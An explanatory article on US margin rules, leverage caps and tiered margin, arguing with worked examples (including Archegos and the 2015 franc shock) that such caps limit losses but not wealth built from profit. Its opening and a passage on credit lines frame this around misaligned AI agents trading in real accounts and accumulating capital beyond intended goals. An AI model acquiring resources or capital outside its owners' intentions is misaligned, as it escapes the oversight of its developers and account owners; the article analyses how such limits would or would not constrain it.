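# Why limits on leverage cap losses but not wealth built from profit

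## Equity, leverage and margin requirements

A margin account is a brokerage account in which the broker lends the customer part of the money to buy securities, which serve as collateral for the loan. Brokers and regulators limit this borrowing. In US stock accounts, they do so mainly by requiring the customer's own stake to be at least a minimum share of the account's holdings. This requirement restrains borrowing, but it is less clear that it restrains wealth, because profit increases the customer's stake, and a larger stake supports a larger position.

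The question matters because AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little supervision, now trade in real accounts. A misaligned agent, one with goals that neither its developers nor the account's owner intended, might seek capital to pursue them.

### An account with $10,000

Suppose a customer deposits $10,000, borrows another $10,000 from the broker and buys $20,000 of stock. The account's equity is the value of its assets minus its debts, which is $20,000 of stock less the $10,000 loan, or $10,000. Its exposure is the total market value of its positions, including those bought with borrowed money, or $20,000. Leverage is exposure divided by equity, which here is 2.

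The legal definition of equity is similar. US brokers must follow the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body. FINRA's Rule 4210 defines equity as the value of the cash and securities in the account minus whatever the customer owes, either in money or in securities sold short (borrowed and sold).

A margin requirement is the minimum equity an account must have against its positions. Initial margin is the equity needed to open a position, and maintenance margin is the equity needed to keep it open. A requirement set as a percentage of exposure caps leverage, because if equity must be at least a fraction *m* of exposure, leverage cannot exceed 1/*m*. A 50% requirement allows leverage of up to 2, and a 25% requirement up to 4.

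Those are the two main US figures for stock. The customer in the example starts exactly at the first, and the table applies the second, the 25% maintenance test, as the price moves. The table leaves out interest on the loan.

| Stock price | Exposure | Loan | Equity | Leverage | Equity required (25%) | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At purchase | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2.00 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
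| Up 10% | $22,000 | $10,000 | $12,000 | 1.83 | $5,500 | +$6,500 |
| Down 10% | $18,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 | 2.25 | $4,500 | +$3,500 |
| Down 35% | $13,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | 4.33 | $3,250 | −$250 |

The loan stays at $10,000 whatever the stock does, so equity absorbs the whole gain or loss. A 10% move in the price changes equity by 20%. Leverage moves in the opposite direction to the price, even without any trading. After the 35% fall, equity is about 23% of exposure and the account fails the test. The threshold is an exposure equal to the loan divided by 1 − *m*, which is $10,000 / 0.75, or about $13,333. The account reaches it when the stock has lost a third of its value.

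At that point the broker can issue a margin call, a demand for more cash or securities. In the last row of the table, the customer could cover the shortfall by depositing $250 or by selling $1,000 of stock. The sale has to be larger because selling at the market price pays down the loan but leaves equity at $3,000, so exposure must fall to $12,000 before equity is a quarter of it.

Liquidation is the forced sale of positions when equity falls below the maintenance margin. It may happen before the customer can act. According to FINRA's *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, a broker does not have to issue a margin call before selling, and may sell enough to pay off the whole loan.

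### Why the lender wants a cushion

The requirement exists because the broker has lent money against collateral whose price moves. If the stock in the example loses more than half its value, selling all of it raises less than $10,000. The customer still owes the difference, but may not have it. The maintenance requirement makes the broker act earlier, at the $13,333 threshold, when the stock can fall by a further quarter before it no longer covers the loan. This gives the broker some time to sell.

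Fidelity's *Meeting the requirements for margin trading* explains that most brokerage firms set "house" requirements at or above the regulatory minimum to protect themselves from market risk and from customers who run up a margin debt they cannot repay. Some firms set requirements for each security, based on factors such as price and volatility. Others assess the whole account and ask for more equity when, for example, it is concentrated in a few holdings or in stocks that are hard to sell.

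The investor bulletin *Understanding Margin Accounts* warns that a broker may raise its house requirement at any time without advance notice, and that customers can lose more than they invested. After its 10% fall, the account has $8,000 of equity and $18,000 of stock, which comfortably meets a 25% requirement. If the broker then raised the requirement on that stock to 50%, the account would need $9,000 of equity and would be $1,000 short, even if the stock's price had not changed that day and the customer had not traded.

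The government's reasons are somewhat wider. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *FINRA Adopts Sweeping Changes to Margin Requirements for Day Trading* (2026), the federal rule is meant to limit credit in the securities markets to reduce excessive leverage among investors and risk to the financial system. Both concerns are about debt, and a lender worried about repayment has little reason to object when the borrower gets richer.

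### Regulation T and Rule 4210

Regulation T, which the Federal Reserve Board issues under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, sets the initial margin requirement for stock. Under eCFR's *Credit by Brokers and Dealers (Regulation T)*, the required margin for most stocks is 50% of current market value, so a customer can buy at leverage of up to 2.

Regulation T applies to transactions, so a broker may keep a loan that complied when the broker made it, even if falling prices later reduce the customer's equity. In the example, the 10% fall leaves equity at about 44% of exposure, which does not breach the regulation. The regulation would require more margin only on a day when new trades create or increase a deficiency. Buying another $1,000 of stock, for instance, would require $500 of margin.

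The customer must meet such a call within the standard settlement cycle plus two business days, unless the broker obtains an extension. If the customer does not pay in full, the broker must sell securities, though it may ignore a deficiency of $1,000 or less.

Once a position is open, FINRA's Rule 4210 sets maintenance margin at 25% of the market value of stock that the customer owns, which implies leverage of at most 4. A customer who buys at leverage of 2 and holds overnight can normally reach 4 only by losing money, because Regulation T also bars withdrawals that would create or increase a deficiency.

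The ratio depends on the asset. Under Rule 4210, a short position in a stock trading at $5 or more requires margin of at least 30% of its market value. Stock that is not eligible for margin requires 100%, which rules out borrowing. US government debt with less than a year to maturity requires only 1%, which allows leverage of 100, compared with 4 for a stock portfolio. Government debt with twenty years or more to maturity requires 6%, which allows leverage of nearly 17.

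Rule 4210 also requires customers to have at least $2,000 of equity to trade with borrowed money. FINRA's *Understanding the New Intraday Margin Requirements* (2026) states that investors with less can still trade in a margin account, but only with the cash they have.

### The end of the pattern day trader rule

For about 25 years, Rule 4210 set a second, higher minimum equity for people who bought and sold the same security within a day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved its removal on April 14, 2026. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2026) describes the old system. A customer who made four or more day trades within five business days became a "pattern day trader", unless those trades were 6% or less of the customer's total trades. A pattern day trader had to keep at least $25,000 of equity in the account at all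 times.

The old rule also limited how much such a customer could buy. For stocks, this limit, called "day-trading buying power", was four times the amount by which the customer's equity at the previous day's close exceeded the maintenance requirement. A customer who ended Monday with $30,000 in cash and no positions could buy up to $120,000 of stock on Tuesday.

FINRA collected data from ten brokers in January 2025 and counted about 1.3 million pattern day traders subject to the rule, or 2.4% of those firms' customers with margin accounts, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026). Many more customers had probably limited their trading to avoid the label.

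In a September podcast from FINRA (2026), James Barry, its senior director for credit regulation, traced the $25,000 requirement to the late 1990s, when a trade cost about $16 in commission. A study at the time found that an active trader needed at least $15,000 to break even on commissions. The requirement had little to do with the size of anyone's positions. With commissions now close to zero, that reasoning no longer applied, and Barry said the choice of $25,000 was difficult to explain.

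The $25,000 equity requirement was a minimum, so removing it let smaller accounts in without raising any limit on large ones. A comparable maximum would be a fixed limit, stated as an amount of money or a number of contracts, that does not rise with equity.

The amendments took effect on June 4, 2026. They replace the pattern day trader label, the $25,000 minimum and the old buying-power formula with the ordinary maintenance requirement, applied throughout the trading day. FINRA (2026) gave brokers that need more time until October 20, 2027 to phase in the changes, so for now a customer's rules depend partly on the broker.

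### The intraday margin level

The new standards are based on the "intraday margin level", which is the cash a customer could withdraw and still meet the maintenance requirement. If the account falls short of the requirement, the level is negative, and its size is the cash the customer would have to add. The last column of the table above gives the level at each price: $5,000 at purchase, $6,500 after the rise, $3,500 after the 10% fall and −$250 after the 35% fall. Even when the level is positive, the customer may not be free to withdraw that amount. On the day of purchase, the example account is exactly at the 50% line of Regulation T, so withdrawing the $5,000 would breach that rule.

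For ordinary stock, each dollar of room supports four dollars of purchases, as Barry noted when he compared the new measure with the old buying power. The example customer could buy another $20,000 of stock, bringing exposure to $40,000 and leverage to 4. Regulation T does not prevent this if the customer sells the extra stock before the close, because it combines all of a day's transactions before testing for a deficiency. If the customer kept the extra stock overnight, they would face a Regulation T call for $10,000.

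If the customer instead bought $24,000 more, exposure would reach $44,000 and the maintenance requirement $11,000, against equity of $10,000. The $1,000 gap is an "intraday margin deficit". A broker may watch accounts in real time and block the order, or it may calculate the deficit once at the end of the day. The end-of-day figure must reflect the largest deficit that followed any of the day's trades, so selling the additional stock before the close does not erase the deficit.

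The customer must cover a deficit as promptly as possible. A customer who makes a practice of paying late, and leaves a deficit unpaid after five business days, faces a freeze of up to 90 days on new borrowing and new short positions. Deficits of up to $1,000 or 5% of equity, whichever is less, do not count towards such a practice.

Buying power used to depend on equity at the previous close, so a profit made in the morning did not increase what the customer could buy that afternoon. Brokers may now use more recent prices, and FINRA noted in its filing that a favourable price move could relax the margin constraint within the day. In the example, a 10% rise before noon would increase the amount available for further purchases from $20,000 to $26,000.

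Brokers differ in how they set intraday buying power. Lightspeed's *New Intraday Margin Rules* describes buying power that may rise or fall during the day. SoFi still starts from the previous day's closing figure and allows up to four times the excess.

Most of those who wrote to the SEC supported the change. The main objection came from the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state and provincial regulators. It argued that free trading apps and social media promoters expose inexperienced investors to the same dangers as before, and that letting brokers choose between real-time and end-of-day checks gives them too much discretion. The SEC replied that margin requirements remain and now also cover options bought on the day they expire, which the old day-trading rules had generally missed. The objection has some merit for small customers, who lose a barrier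 that kept many of them from trading often with borrowed money, but it does not concern how large a successful account may become.

When Rule 4210 treats large accounts differently, it usually eases their requirements. In a portfolio margin account, the broker sets the margin requirement based on the combined risk of the positions. If the account holds less than $5 million in equity, it must keep margin during the day much as it would overnight. Above that figure, this requirement does not apply, though the broker must still monitor intraday risk. For certain government and mortgage-related securities, a broker need not require any margin from a very rich customer who meets the rule's disclosure conditions. To qualify, the customer's net worth must be $45 million or more, and their financial assets must come to $40 million or more.

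## Why a limit on leverage is not a limit on wealth

Regulation T and Rule 4210 set minimum amounts of equity but no maximum. Whether a leverage cap could still hold back a successful account depends on how profit changes the position the account may hold. The argument that a cap cannot hold it back indefinitely has five steps.

1. A leverage cap limits exposure to L times equity, where L is the highest leverage the rule allows.
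2. Profit adds to equity.
3. Permitted exposure therefore rises with profit, by L dollars for each dollar of profit that stays in the account.
4. The rule contains no maximum for equity.
5. The rule alone therefore never stops the account from growing.

Anyone can check steps 1 and 4 by reading the rule. FINRA, for example, says its 2026 intraday standards are meant to keep equity "commensurate with" exposure, and an account of any size can meet that aim. Step 2 follows from the definition of equity and step 3 from arithmetic, although brokers and exchanges differ in how soon they count a profit as equity.

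An account may still stop growing because it loses money, it runs out of profitable trades, or its owner withdraws the profit. The argument implies only that the leverage cap does not stop a profitable account from growing.

### Growth from one period to the next

Let E(t) be equity at the start of a period, ℓ the account's leverage, r the return on its exposure and i the interest rate on its debt. The account holds positions worth ℓE(t) and owes (ℓ−1)E(t). It earns r on the positions and pays i on the debt, so at the end of the period its equity is:

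E(t+1) = E(t) × [1 + ℓr − (ℓ−1)i], where ℓ is at most L.

The bracket equals 1 + i + ℓ(r − i). When the positions earn more than the loan costs, higher leverage means faster growth, so for any given return the cap limits growth in each period to i + L(r − i). With a cap of 2, a return of 5% and interest of 1%, equity can grow by at most 9% in the period.

Final equity is starting equity, E(0), multiplied by the growth factor for each period. The cap on leverage limits the size of each factor but not the number of factors. If equity grows by at least a fixed positive fraction g every period, it reaches at least E(0) × (1+g)^n after n periods, which exceeds any chosen amount once n is large enough. At 2% a month, equity grows tenfold in a little under ten years and a hundredfold in under twenty.

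A leverage cap limits the ratio of exposure to equity, and the limit is the same for an account of any size. Under a cap of 2, an account with $10,000 of equity can have up to $20,000 of exposure, and one with $100,000 can have up to $200,000.

Profit lowers leverage, so to keep its leverage constant, an account has to borrow more as it gains. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) gives the example of a bank that aims for leverage of 10. The bank starts with securities worth 100, debt of 90 and equity of 10. If the securities rise by 1%, equity becomes 11 and leverage falls to 9.18. To return to 10, the bank borrows another 9 to buy more securities. More generally, after a profit of P, an account with constant leverage ℓ can borrow a further (ℓ−1) × P to buy assets.

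Some financial firms do use this room to borrow more. In US data for 1963 to 2006, Adrian and Shin found that household leverage fell when household assets rose in value, as it would if households did not respond to the gain. Commercial banks' leverage often stayed the same as their assets grew, which suggests they were aiming for a fixed ratio. Securities brokers and dealers, including the Wall Street investment banks, raised their leverage as their assets grew.

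### The same returns with and without a fixed limit

Suppose an account starts with $100,000 and earns 1% a month on its exposure for twelve years, with no interest on debt or cash. The table shows its equity under three policies.

| Month | Leverage held at 2 | Exposure fixed at $200,000 | No borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 36 | $204,000 | $172,000 | $143,000 |
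| 72 | $416,000 | $244,000 | $205,000 |
| 108 | $849,000 | $316,000 | $293,000 |
| 144 | $1,732,000 | $388,000 | $419,000 |

The first two accounts start with the same position and each earn $2,000 in the first month. The account with constant leverage then increases its exposure in proportion to its equity, so it grows by 2% every month and reaches about $1.73 million. By then its exposure is about $3.46 million, still within the same 2:1 cap.

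The account with fixed exposure earns $2,000 every month. After 50 months its equity equals its exposure, so it has no debt, and from then on its profit accumulates as cash. Its monthly growth rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%, but never to zero. A fixed limit on exposure therefore makes growth linear instead of exponential, but doesn't stop it.

The account that never borrows overtakes the one with fixed exposure in month 128. Over a long enough period, a fixed limit on exposure restrains a profitable account more than a ban on borrowing does.

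Real returns vary from month to month, and in a bad month an account with leverage of 2 loses twice as large a share of its equity as an account without debt. The example gives every account the same steady return to isolate the effect of the rules.

### Limits on a ratio, a loss, a position or total equity

The word "limit" covers rules with very different effects on an account that is making money.

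| What the rule limits | Form of the rule | Effect while the account is profitable |
|---|---|---|
| A ratio | Exposure may not exceed L times equity | Permitted exposure rises with equity, and growth can stay exponential |
| A loss | Trading stops after a loss of a set amount or share of equity | None until the loss occurs |
| A position | Exposure may not exceed a fixed amount or number of contracts | Growth becomes linear if the limit covers everything the account can trade |
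| Total equity | Equity may not exceed a fixed amount | Growth stops at that amount |

A margin requirement limits the ratio of a trader's positions to the account's equity. It also partly limits losses, because the broker liquidates a losing position before the equity runs out. Position limits in futures law are fixed, but they usually apply to one product at a time, so a trader who reaches one can still buy something else. Only a maximum on total equity, such as a profit sweep (an automatic withdrawal of everything above a set amount), directly stops the account from growing.

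A fixed limit on debt is less restrictive than a fixed limit on exposure. According to Interactive Brokers' *Portfolio Margin*, the broker's Australian arm caps margin loans to retail clients at 50,000 Australian dollars. A client who reaches the cap cannot open positions that increase the margin requirement, but the cap does not apply to the client's own money. If the account in the table could never owe more than $100,000, it would reach about $738,000 after 144 months. That is less than half its value at constant leverage, but nearly twice its value with fixed exposure. Growth stays exponential because each dollar of profit still buys another dollar of stock.

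### Portfolio margin

Step 1 treats L as a constant, which is accurate for a simple percentage requirement but not for every margin rule. Under portfolio margin, the requirement is the largest loss the account's positions would suffer in a set of hypothetical market moves.

For a single stock, Interactive Brokers tests price moves of up to 15% in either direction. A customer who owns $100,000 of one stock and nothing else would lose $15,000 in the worst case, so the maintenance margin would be 15%, which allows leverage of about 6.7. The margin to open a position is 10% higher than that, which lowers the initial leverage to about 6.1. For a broad stock index, the largest tested fall is 8%, so the permitted leverage is higher. If a large share of the account is in one holding, the broker can require a 30% margin, which allows leverage of only 3.3. The broker's tests using historical price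 moves may also raise any of these requirements.

The permitted leverage therefore depends on the mix of positions in the account, not on their total size. Doubling every position doubles the loss in every test, which doubles the requirement. An account with twice the equity can hold a portfolio twice as large, and step 3 still applies.

Where account size does matter, larger accounts get easier terms. Interactive Brokers requires $110,000 of equity to convert an existing account to portfolio margin, and it blocks trades that increase the margin requirement if equity falls below $100,000. According to eCFR, Regulation T, which sets a 50% initial margin requirement, does not apply to credit that complies with a portfolio margining system under SEC-approved rules. Intraday terms also loosen at $5 million of equity, a threshold FINRA told the SEC was appropriate given the nature of portfolio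 margin activity. An account that grew from $50,000 to $5 million on its own profits could qualify for higher leverage along the way.

### Leverage tiers and futures margin

Many derivatives venues lower the maximum leverage as a position grows. This is common for perpetual futures, which are contracts that track an asset's price and never expire. One schedule in Robinhood's *Perpetual futures margin tiers by contract* allows leverage of up to 10 for positions of up to $1 million. The maximum falls in steps to 2 for positions between $10 million and $20 million, and to 1 above $20 million. The schedule lists the maximum position size as "No limit".

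Each margin rate applies only to the part of the position within its tier. Robinhood's *Perpetual futures margin tiers and leverage* gives the example of a $1.3 million bitcoin position. The first $1 million requires 10% margin and the other $300,000 requires 14.29%, for a total of $142,870.

The same method gives a margin requirement of about $7.66 million for a $20 million position, or leverage of about 2.6. Each dollar of exposure above $20 million requires a full dollar of margin, so exposure in that contract can exceed its margin by at most about $12.3 million, however large the account becomes. The schedule therefore works much like a fixed limit on debt, and slows growth without capping it. It also applies to each contract separately, so a trader can use the lower tiers again in another contract.

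Hyperliquid, a crypto derivatives exchange, restricts large positions less. Under its *Margin tiers*, the highest leverage on bitcoin is 40 for positions of up to $150 million and 20 for larger ones. For many smaller coins, it falls from 10 to 5 once a position exceeds $3 million or $20 million, depending on the coin. The schedule sets no maximum position size. Maintenance margin on bitcoin is 1.25% of the first $150 million and 2.5% of the rest, so a $150 million position needs $1.875 million and a $300 million position needs $5.625 million. Above the threshold, each dollar of equity supports less exposure, but the amount does not fall further as the position grows.

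Retail currency trading has similar arrangements. cTrader's *Dynamic leverage*, a trading platform guide, gives an example with leverage of 500 on the first $1 million of exposure, 200 on the next $4 million and 100 on anything above that.

Tiers are stricter when the lower leverage applies to the whole position. Polymarket, a prediction market company that also offers leveraged trading, uses this method for initial margin. Suppose such a venue allowed leverage of 10 on positions up to $1 million and 5 on larger ones. An account with $100,000 of equity could hold a $1 million position, but could not hold a larger one until its equity passed $200,000. Between those two amounts, its equity would grow linearly, like that of the account with fixed exposure.

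Tiers would contradict step 3 only if the last tier banned any increase in the position. That would be a fixed position limit, which slows growth but does not stop it.

Futures exchanges set margin as an amount of money per contract, so the number of contracts an account can hold rises with its equity. If a contract worth $100,000 requires $10,000 of margin, an account with $50,000 can hold five contracts, and $10,000 of profit would let it hold a sixth. The exchange can raise the requirement when prices become more volatile, so the same equity supports fewer contracts.

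### Credit lines for businesses

A business that wants to grow with borrowed money faces different limits, because its lenders usually look at its collateral or earnings. *Accounts Receivable and Inventory Financing* (2000), a handbook from the US national bank supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, describes loans against unpaid customer invoices and inventory. The lender multiplies the value of the eligible collateral by a percentage, called the advance rate, to get the borrowing base. In a typical revolving credit line, the business can borrow, repay and borrow again up to the borrowing base or the amount written in the loan note, whichever is less.

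With an advance rate of 80%, for example, $1 million of eligible invoices gives a borrowing base of $800,000. If the note is for $750,000, the business can borrow the full amount. If its eligible invoices then double, the borrowing base rises to $1.6 million, but the business still cannot borrow more than $750,000 under that note.

The borrowing base works like a leverage cap. If a lender advances a fraction *a* of the value of all a firm's assets, the owners must fund the rest, so assets cannot exceed equity divided by 1 − *a*. If *a* is 80%, the maximum leverage is 5. The maximum is lower if some assets are not eligible.

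The note amount is a fixed limit on one loan, not on the firm. Revolving lines usually last one to three years, and the firm can seek a larger one or borrow elsewhere. It can also buy assets with its own profits. For one common type of these loans, the OCC describes the ideal outcome as the borrower building enough equity, through profits or new investment, that it no longer needs the financing.

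Most corporate debt in the United States depends on earnings rather than on specific assets. Lian and Ma (2020), in *Anatomy of Corporate Borrowing Constraints*, classified the debt of US non-financial companies and found that 80% of it by value rested mainly on cash flow from operations and 20% on specific assets. But among firms with assets below the median in the paper's main database, the typical firm had just 8% of its debt in the cash-flow category, compared with 85% for a typical larger firm. A new business is therefore more likely to depend on collateral, and may gain access to credit based on earnings as it grows.

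A common form of the earnings rule limits a firm's total debt to a multiple of its operating earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation over the past twelve months. The median multiple was about 3.5. At that multiple, a firm that earns $10 million a year can owe up to $35 million, and if its earnings rise to $12 million, it can owe up to $42 million.

This rule rewards profit in two ways. Retained earnings add to the firm's equity, and higher earnings raise the amount it may borrow, even if the owners take the profit out. A firm whose annual earnings equal 15% of its assets could borrow up to 52.5% of their value, which is leverage of about 2.1. At 20%, the permitted leverage would be about 3.3.

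There is good evidence that firms with earnings-based debt limits borrow more when their earnings rise. Among large firms with these limits in their debt contracts, Lian and Ma found that an extra dollar of earnings went with about 28 cents of additional net borrowing. They found no such relationship among firms that borrowed mainly against assets. More profitable firms may also have better reasons to invest, so Lian and Ma studied an accounting rule change that made companies count employee stock options as an expense. The change altered reported earnings without directly affecting cash, and it affected borrowing only among firms with earnings-based limits.

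When a firm exceeds its permitted debt, its lenders can demand immediate repayment. They rarely do so, but they use the threat to restrict the firm's investments or replace its managers, for example, which a margin lender usually cannot do. *Sophisticated Borrowing Constraints and Macroeconomic Dynamics* (Ebsim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) therefore models these limits as thresholds that transfer control rights to creditors, not as hard stops on borrowing. If a misaligned agent ran the firm, this would give outsiders a real means of controlling it. However, lenders gain this power only when debt is too high relative to earnings, so a firm that becomes more profitable without borrowing more moves further from the threshold.

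### Growth without borrowing

The strictest leverage cap is a ban on borrowing. Regulation T provides for cash accounts, in which a customer can buy securities only with money already in the account or by promising to pay in full promptly. Without borrowing, ℓ is 1, so the interest term drops out of the recursion and leaves E(t+1) = E(t) × (1 + r). The customer can still sell at a profit and reinvest the larger sum, which is how the account without borrowing in the earlier table reached $419,000.

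Economists call the business version of this self-financing. Moll (2014), in *Productivity Losses from Financial Frictions*, models an economy in which entrepreneurs differ in productivity and can borrow only against collateral. Productive but poor entrepreneurs can overcome this constraint by saving their profits, provided they stay productive long enough to build up capital. The equivalent condition for a trading account is that its edge, the expected return above the interest rate, lasts long enough.

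The model assumes constant returns to scale, so a firm with twice the capital and labour produces twice the output. As a result, an entrepreneur's saving is proportional to wealth, and a rich entrepreneur's wealth can grow at the same percentage rate as that of an equally productive poor one. The recursion similarly applies the same r to an account of any size. In both cases this assumption matters more than the borrowing rule, because if returns fell as the firm or account grew, growth would slow under any leverage cap.

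Moll also notes that fixed costs can disrupt self-financing. An entrepreneur far too poor to buy necessary equipment may decide not to save for it, even if it would be very profitable. This barrier holds back small firms, much as the $2,000 minimum in Rule 4210 keeps the smallest accounts from borrowing, but it does not restrain firms that have already passed it.

### Profits that exist only on paper

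A gain increases an account's borrowing capacity even if the account has not sold anything. Regulation T calculates equity from current market value, so equity includes unrealised gains, which are gains on positions the account still holds. The calculation uses the previous day's closing price, except on the day of a trade.

In the earlier example of the $10,000 account, a 10% rise leaves the customer with $22,000 of stock and $12,000 of equity. The 50% requirement is now $11,000, so the customer has $1,000 of excess equity. From the next day, the customer can withdraw that amount or use it as margin to buy another $2,000 of stock, without selling any of the original shares.

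The customer can also have the broker record the excess for later use in a separate entry called a special memorandum account. According to the eCFR, payments and transfers out of this account reduce its balance. A later fall in the stock price does not reduce it. The customer can therefore use a past gain to meet the initial requirement on a new purchase even after losing some of that gain, as long as the margin account still meets the maintenance requirement.

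On crypto exchanges the process can be much faster. Hyperliquid's *Margining* explains that, under the default settings, unrealised profit automatically becomes available as initial margin for new positions. Suppose a trader uses $100,000 to open a $4 million bitcoin position at 40x leverage. If the price rises by 1%, the trader's equity grows to $140,000, enough for $5.6 million of exposure at the same leverage. The existing position is now worth $4.04 million, so the trader can open another $1.56 million of positions.

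The same trader could not withdraw any of the $40,000 profit. Hyperliquid requires customers who withdraw money to leave margin worth at least 10% of all open positions, or $404,000 in this case. Polymarket has the same 10% minimum. Both venues are therefore stricter about withdrawing profit than about using it to increase a position.

Unrealised gains can also lead to further gains, as Adrian and Shin point out, if purchases with newly borrowed money push the price up. Those gains then support further borrowing. The process also works in reverse. When the bank in their example holds securities worth 110 and their value falls by 1, it has to sell 9 to bring its leverage back to 10, and those sales may push the price down again.

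## How far leverage caps limit losses

A leverage cap protects the lender more than the borrower. If the broker sells a losing position in time, the sale repays the loan in full and the borrower's equity absorbs the whole loss. The cap does not limit how much of that equity the borrower can lose.

In the earlier example of a $10,000 account with $20,000 of stock, the account reaches the 25% maintenance margin when the stock has lost a third of its value. If the broker then sells everything for $13,333, it recovers its $10,000 loan and the owner keeps $3,333. Suppose the owner borrows at 2:1 again and the next stock also falls by a third. The broker again recovers its loan, and the owner is left with $1,111. That is too little for further borrowing under FINRA's rules, though the owner can still lose the rest.

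Large investors can lose just as heavily. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had borrowed to invest in AI stocks, lost about 67% in July 2026, according to an investor letter described by PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that the fund began selling stocks as it faced many margin calls, and that the investment firm Citadel bought most of its public stock positions. The fund survived and told its investors that it had removed all its leverage.

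Ignoring interest, an account at leverage ℓ loses all its equity if the price falls by a fraction 1/ℓ. The table applies this to an account with $10,000 of equity. The last column shows what happens if the price drops by 30% before the broker can sell.

| Leverage | Exposure | Fall that wipes out equity | Result of a sudden 30% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20,000 | 50% | $4,000 left |
| 4 | $40,000 | 25% | $2,000 owed to the broker |
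| 20 | $200,000 | 5% | $50,000 owed to the broker |

### When the price jumps past the liquidation level

Liquidation protects the lender only if the broker can sell at a price close to the one that triggered the sale. Prices sometimes jump, for example when news breaks overnight, and the broker must then accept the next available price. An account exactly at its maintenance margin has equity equal to a fraction *m* of its exposure, so a jump of more than *m* against the customer leaves them in debt. If the position in the $10,000 account fell by 40% overnight, from the $13,333 threshold to $8,000, the customer would still owe $2,000 after the sale.

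A jump of this kind hit currency traders around the world on January 15, 2015, when the Swiss National Bank unexpectedly stopped holding down the franc against the euro. Betting that the franc would fall had become popular, and traders considered it safe, according to Fortune (2015). The franc instead rose by as much as 41% against the euro that day, and dealers at several large banks struggled to process orders, Swissinfo reported.

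Suppose a trader with €10,000 of equity had borrowed and sold €200,000 worth of francs, for leverage of 20. Buying the francs back at the day's peak would have cost €282,000. The €82,000 loss would have wiped out the trader's equity and left a debt of €72,000 to the broker. Only an account with leverage below about 2.4 could have absorbed the full move.

The US currency broker FXCM (2015) announced the same day that its clients owed it about $225 million after losing everything in their accounts. The company said it might therefore be in breach of some regulatory capital requirements. It survived with a $300 million loan from the investment company Leucadia, according to Finance Magnates' *FXCM’s Retail Business Reports January Metrics in the Green*. Interactive Brokers faced losses of $120 million from its clients' accounts.

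FXCM later explained that risk management systems only allow for moves of three to six standard deviations, Finance Magnates reported. Setting any margin requirement below 100% similarly means judging how far a price could move before the broker can sell. A lower leverage cap makes client debts rarer but cannot rule them out, especially for short positions, where the price can rise without limit.

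### The growth of Archegos

Archegos Capital Management collapsed in March 2021 after its equity had grown very quickly. It was Bill Hwang's family office, a firm that invests a private fortune. Hwang had returned outside investors' money after his previous business, Tiger Asia, pleaded guilty in a 2012 insider trading case.

Archegos took most of its positions through total return swaps with about a dozen banks and brokers. In such a swap, the bank pays the client if a share's price rises, and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client deposits an initial margin but does not own the shares. The bank normally buys them itself, so that its gains on the shares cover its payments to the client.

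The table uses figures from the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), except for the final exposure figure. Archegos gave that figure to its banks, and it appears in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a special committee of the bank's board published after an investigation with outside lawyers.

| Date | Equity | Exposure | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | 6.4 |
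| January 1, 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | 7.0 |
| March 22, 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion | about 4.4 |
| March 25, 2021 | $9.2 billion | about $120 billion | about 13 |

Archegos's equity grew about 22.5 times in just under a year. The multiple is so high partly because the period begins just after Archegos lost heavily at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Measured from February 2020, when equity was about $3.5 billion, growth was roughly tenfold.

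Archegos's exposure grew more slowly than its equity in the year to March 22, 2021, so its leverage fell. Judged by leverage alone, it was safer than a year earlier, but four days later it was in default.

### How its own purchases raised its equity

According to the SEC, Archegos's own buying drove up the value of its portfolio. When it entered a new swap, the bank bought shares to cover its side of the contract, which pushed up the share price. This produced a gain on every swap Archegos already held on that company. Archegos could collect the gain in cash and use it as initial margin for more swaps.

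Between October and December 2020, Credit Suisse alone had to pay Archegos nearly $1.13 billion because Archegos's positions had risen in value. At the bank's standard margin rate of 7.5%, that money would have covered the initial margin on about $15 billion of new swaps.

When an analyst asked Hwang in June 2020 whether a rise in the media company ViacomCBS's share price was a sign of strength, he replied, "It is a sign of me buying." In early 2021 Archegos often accounted for more than 20% of a day's trading in its main holdings, and occasionally more than 40%. By late March, its exposure was equivalent to over half the shares it estimated were available to trade in ViacomCBS, and over 70% of those in the Chinese education company GSX Techedu.

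The banks calculated gains on the swaps from closing prices, and Archegos bought heavily in the last half hour of trading. The SEC alleged that it did this partly to raise the closing price and so obtain more margin for purchases the next day.

At the start of 2021, Archegos had exposure to 185 million ViacomCBS shares, worth $6.7 billion. By March 22 the share price had reached $100, which added about $11.8 billion to their value. That gain equals roughly 40% of the increase in Archegos's total equity over the period.

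Other investors may have contributed to the rise. Law360's *USA v. HWANG* notes that a former Archegos trader agreed at trial that an Oprah Winfrey interview had lifted the ViacomCBS price at one point. But the price fell after Archegos stopped buying, and ViacomCBS closed at $41.71 on April 23. At that price, Archegos's peak exposure of 286 million shares would have been worth about $11.9 billion, or $16.7 billion less than on March 22.

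Much of the $36 billion was paper profit that Archegos could not have turned into cash. In internal analyses, Archegos found that selling the whole portfolio at 15% of normal daily trading volume would take more than two months, and the largest positions would take longer. Selling would also have removed the demand that supported the prices.

By the second half of 2020, Archegos was reaching its banks' limits on swaps in individual companies, and the banks were demanding more margin for concentrated positions. Archegos responded by recruiting more banks and lying to the ones it had. It repeatedly told them that its largest position was about 35% of its equity. In one call in late 2020 it gave a figure of 30%, when its ViacomCBS position was 98%.

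Archegos gave its banks inaccurate answers, which makes it weaker evidence about what lenders would allow an honest client to do. Some banks would probably have refused to extend more credit if the answers had been accurate. But Credit Suisse's committee concluded that the bank had ample information to act, despite what Archegos concealed.

### Margin fixed in dollars

Ordinary margin requirements rise with the price of the stock, but Credit Suisse set the initial margin on Archegos's swaps as a percentage of their starting value and kept it at that dollar amount. Most of the swaps ran for about two years without resetting to current prices.

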